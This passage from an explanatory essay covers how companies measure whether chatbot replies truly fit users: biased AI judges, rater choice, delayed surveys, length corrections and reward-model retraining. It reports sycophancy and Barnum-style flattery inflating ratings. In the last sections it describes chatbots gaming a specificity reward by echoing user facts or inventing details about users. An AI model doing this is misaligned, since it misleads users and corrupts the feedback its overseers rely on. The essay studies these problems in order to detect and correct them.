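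Agreement between several AI judges is not a substitute for human judgment. Zhang, Liu and August asked people and five models which facts about a user were relevant to a request. The models agreed strongly with each other, but marked 20 to 40 percent more facts as relevant than people did. An AI judge with the same tendency would credit advice for fitting the user when it included personal details that people consider padding.

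The wording and order of the material can also affect ratings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how rephrasing a question affects AI judges' verdicts, including verdicts on whether a reply is specific or generic. Hong and colleagues found that reversing the order of two replies changed their judge's verdict in 9.3 percent of comparisons, so they ran each comparison both ways and averaged the results. Researchers scoring generality need to do the same.

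### Better questions and better raters

A company can't run a swap test on every conversation, but it can change the questions it asks and whom it asks. The simplest change is to replace the single thumbs-up with two questions, such as "Did you feel understood?" and "Did this help you decide what to do?"

People can rate felt fit and quality differently, as Ibrahim's participants did when they rated an affirming chatbot higher for support but not for practical advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar difference in an experiment where 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. A label that described the effects of sycophancy slightly lowered their ratings of the chatbot's quality, by 0.14 standard deviations, but no label made them feel detectably less understood.

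A user's general liking for a reply can influence their ratings of both its fit and its quality. When Kirk's participants picked their favourite of four opening replies and, separately, the one that felt most personalised, they chose the same reply 79.4 percent of the time. They may have preferred personal replies, or assumed that a reply they liked must be personal. Asking a second question also takes users longer, so fewer will answer. The company still has to decide which answer to train on, and it gains nothing from asking separately if it adds the two together.

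#### Independent and expert raters

An outside rater has no reason to feel flattered by a remark about Priya's courage. Outsiders can also predict users' preferences fairly well. Hong and colleagues gave ten annotators 800 pairs of replies in which the logs indicated which one the user had preferred. The annotators, who had no information about the user beyond the conversation, chose the same reply 83 percent of the time. (In some pairs the user had not actually made a choice, and the researchers assumed that a regenerated reply was better than the one it replaced.)

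The other 17 percent could include cases where the Barnum effect swayed the user, but also cases where the user knew something the annotators didn't. Tom may have rejected a sensible suggestion because he tried it last year, and an outside rater would count his rejection as a mistake.

Outsiders without training may not recognise good advice either. In one comparison in the medical experiments, people rated doctors' answers 3.42 out of 5 on average, accurate AI answers 3.56 and inaccurate AI answers 3.66, and the differences were not significant. Experts should do better on medical facts, but they are expensive, and the specialists in Luettgau's trial showed only slight to fair agreement about which personal advice was harmful. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), ordinary people, clinically trained raters and AI judges all assess the same replies to people seeking emotional support, which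 is a useful design for deciding when experts are worth the money. Outside rating also means that strangers read private conversations, so users have to agree to it or the company has to remove identifying details, which also removes context.

#### Ratings that come later

A rating three weeks later gives the user time to find out whether the firm would extend the offer. Such ratings may still not measure results. In Luettgau's trial, people who had followed advice felt it had helped whether the conversation was about a personal problem or a hobby. In *Tailored to you*, people returned to a chatbot repeatedly for relationship advice, and many changes appeared in every group, including the one without personalisation. Without that comparison group, the researchers might have credited personalisation with changes that came from using any chatbot for a while.

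Delaying a survey also loses respondents unevenly. If half of all users are satisfied, but satisfied users are twice as likely to answer, 67 percent of the answers will come from satisfied users. A company can reduce the problem by choosing a random sample in advance and paying people to reply. It can also ask about events ("Did you ask for more time? What did the firm say?") before it asks for opinions. Delay also means that feedback on a model arrives after its successor has gone into training.

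#### Written criteria

Criteria written before anyone reads the reply leave less room for a warm impression to sway the rating. For Priya's question, the criteria might be that the reply takes account of the Friday deadline, suggests asking for an extension and doesn't assume that she has savings. *LUNAR* first had a model answer each request without any information about the user, and then asked which facts about that user could improve the answer. Those facts became the criteria, so a reply earned no credit for personalisation by repeating what the generic answer had already said.

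To test whether their criteria measured what they should, Kelley and colleagues rescored their marketing campaigns using criteria for a different company and for an unrelated task. The advantage of personalised AI disappeared, as it should if the original criteria captured something about the specific job and not just fluent writing. Human experts gave weaker support for that advantage. When 200 of them compared a sample of 100 campaigns, the difference between personalised and generic AI was not significant.

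Writing criteria for each request takes time, though a model can draft them for people to check. Their main weakness is that a chatbot can learn to satisfy them by mentioning every fact about the user, whether or not it helps. In *LUNAR*, models that scored higher for personalisation tended to do worse on privacy, for example by reciting precise times and places from the user's records.

### Correcting for length, style and generality

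Instead of collecting new ratings, a company can adjust the ones it has. Researchers already do this for length. They add a term to the scoring model so that the log odds of choosing reply A over reply B become

score of A − score of B + *b* × (length of A − length of B)

and let the data determine *b*. They then compare the chatbots' scores as if all replies had the same length. The analysis of style on Chatbot Arena adds similar terms for formatting.

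Kirk and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57. If the same held for a choice between two equally good replies, people would pick one that was 200 characters longer 71 percent of the time. After the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage of the model trained on pooled ratings shrank considerably, but the model trained on individual ratings kept a significant lead over the ordinary model.

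Replacing length with a generality score in this formula would show whether users choose general replies more often than their quality warrants, provided the data also include an independent measure of quality. Kirk and colleagues come closest to such an estimate, and their result goes against the worry about the Barnum effect, since users seem to have liked specific replies more than flattering ones. They had GPT-5.4 score replies from 1 to 10 on several traits, then adjusted for length. Each extra point for specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy.

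The score was higher for concrete, tailored content than for platitudes, but concrete advice can still suit almost anyone. It wasn't designed to detect Barnum statements that seem personal, and a judge model might count them as tailored. Only a quarter of the conversations were about emotional wellbeing. Even so, the dataset is large, its ratings came from people who had asked the questions themselves, and it gives no sign that plain vagueness raises ratings.

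#### Retraining the reward model

Engineers can also correct the reward model directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had ranked and used GPT-4o to make each rejected answer vaguer. They then trained reward models to prefer the original winner to the vaguer answer. The models' disagreement with human majorities about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The method takes little effort because software can produce the new examples.

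This training can also correct for a bias the reward model doesn't have. When the same method was applied to flattery, disagreement with people rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. The reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the training widened that gap. Agreement with people is a questionable target when people may be the source of the bias. Still, the same risk applies to generality, so a company should find out which way its reward model errs before penalising either trait.

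### When a correction removes real fit

One way to adjust for the Barnum effect is to ask users how well each reply suited them and subtract the part of the rating that this predicts, but doing so also removes credit for replies that do fit. Suppose ratings rise by half a point for each point of felt fit. A reply that uses Priya's deadline and a skilful Barnum reply each score two points higher for felt fit than a bland one, so each gains a point in the overall rating. The correction takes that point from both, so the reward model is trained on ratings that favour the helpful reply less.

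Adjusting for length has the same problem on a smaller scale, since some replies are longer because they cover more of the user's situation. In Kirk's data, specific replies tended to be longer, so adjusting for length removes some credit for specificity unless the analysis also includes a measure of specificity.

The correction should remove only felt fit that real fit doesn't explain. One way to estimate this is to compare replies that experts consider equally suitable for the user but that contain different numbers of Barnum statements. If users rate the replies with more of these statements as more useful, that difference is a candidate for removal. The crossed design can give a similar estimate for the label, since random assignment ensures that people who believe the claim have not received better advice. Both methods need experts or experiments at the start, but a company could then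 apply the estimate to ordinary ratings and repeat the measurement periodically.

### When a chatbot learns to sound specific

If a company instead rewards specific wording, the simplest way for a model to earn the reward is to repeat what the user said. "As someone who has spent six years in the same job and has an offer that lapses on Friday, you'll know that part of you values stability" contains two personal facts that have no bearing on the rest of the sentence, but the user might well be impressed. *Apollonion* (2024), which proposes an automatic score for how closely a reply matches a user's profile, acknowledges that a copy of the profile would score highest.

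A model can also invent details. Zhang, Liu and August had a model list facts about real users from their conversations, and people then judged whether the evidence supported each one. Over half of the doubtful items were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. In another case, the model took five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter and attributed it to the user. Rewarding a chatbot for personal detail encourages it to use such "facts", and some users will accept them, as many of Forer's students accepted his generic personality sketch.

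Invented claims are the easier of the two to catch. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses a judge that extracts each claim a reply makes about the user and checks it against what the user has revealed. The tasks include describing the user's home and guessing what stresses them most, which encourage a model to make things up. Zhang, Liu and August trained a small model to flag unsupported facts and sent those back for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, this raised the share people accepted from 58 to over 90 percent.

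Echoing is harder to catch because everything in the reply is true, but engineers can test whether a repeated detail affects the advice. They can change the deadline in Priya's message from Friday to the end of next month, leave the rest alone, and ask the chatbot again. If it still tells her to take her time and talk to someone she trusts, the deadline had no effect on the advice. If it first told her to ring the firm today and now suggests waiting for her annual review, it was using the deadline. Engineers can run this test on thousands of conversations without asking users for ratings, and can reward only the details that change the advice. They would still need people to judge whether the advice changed for the better.
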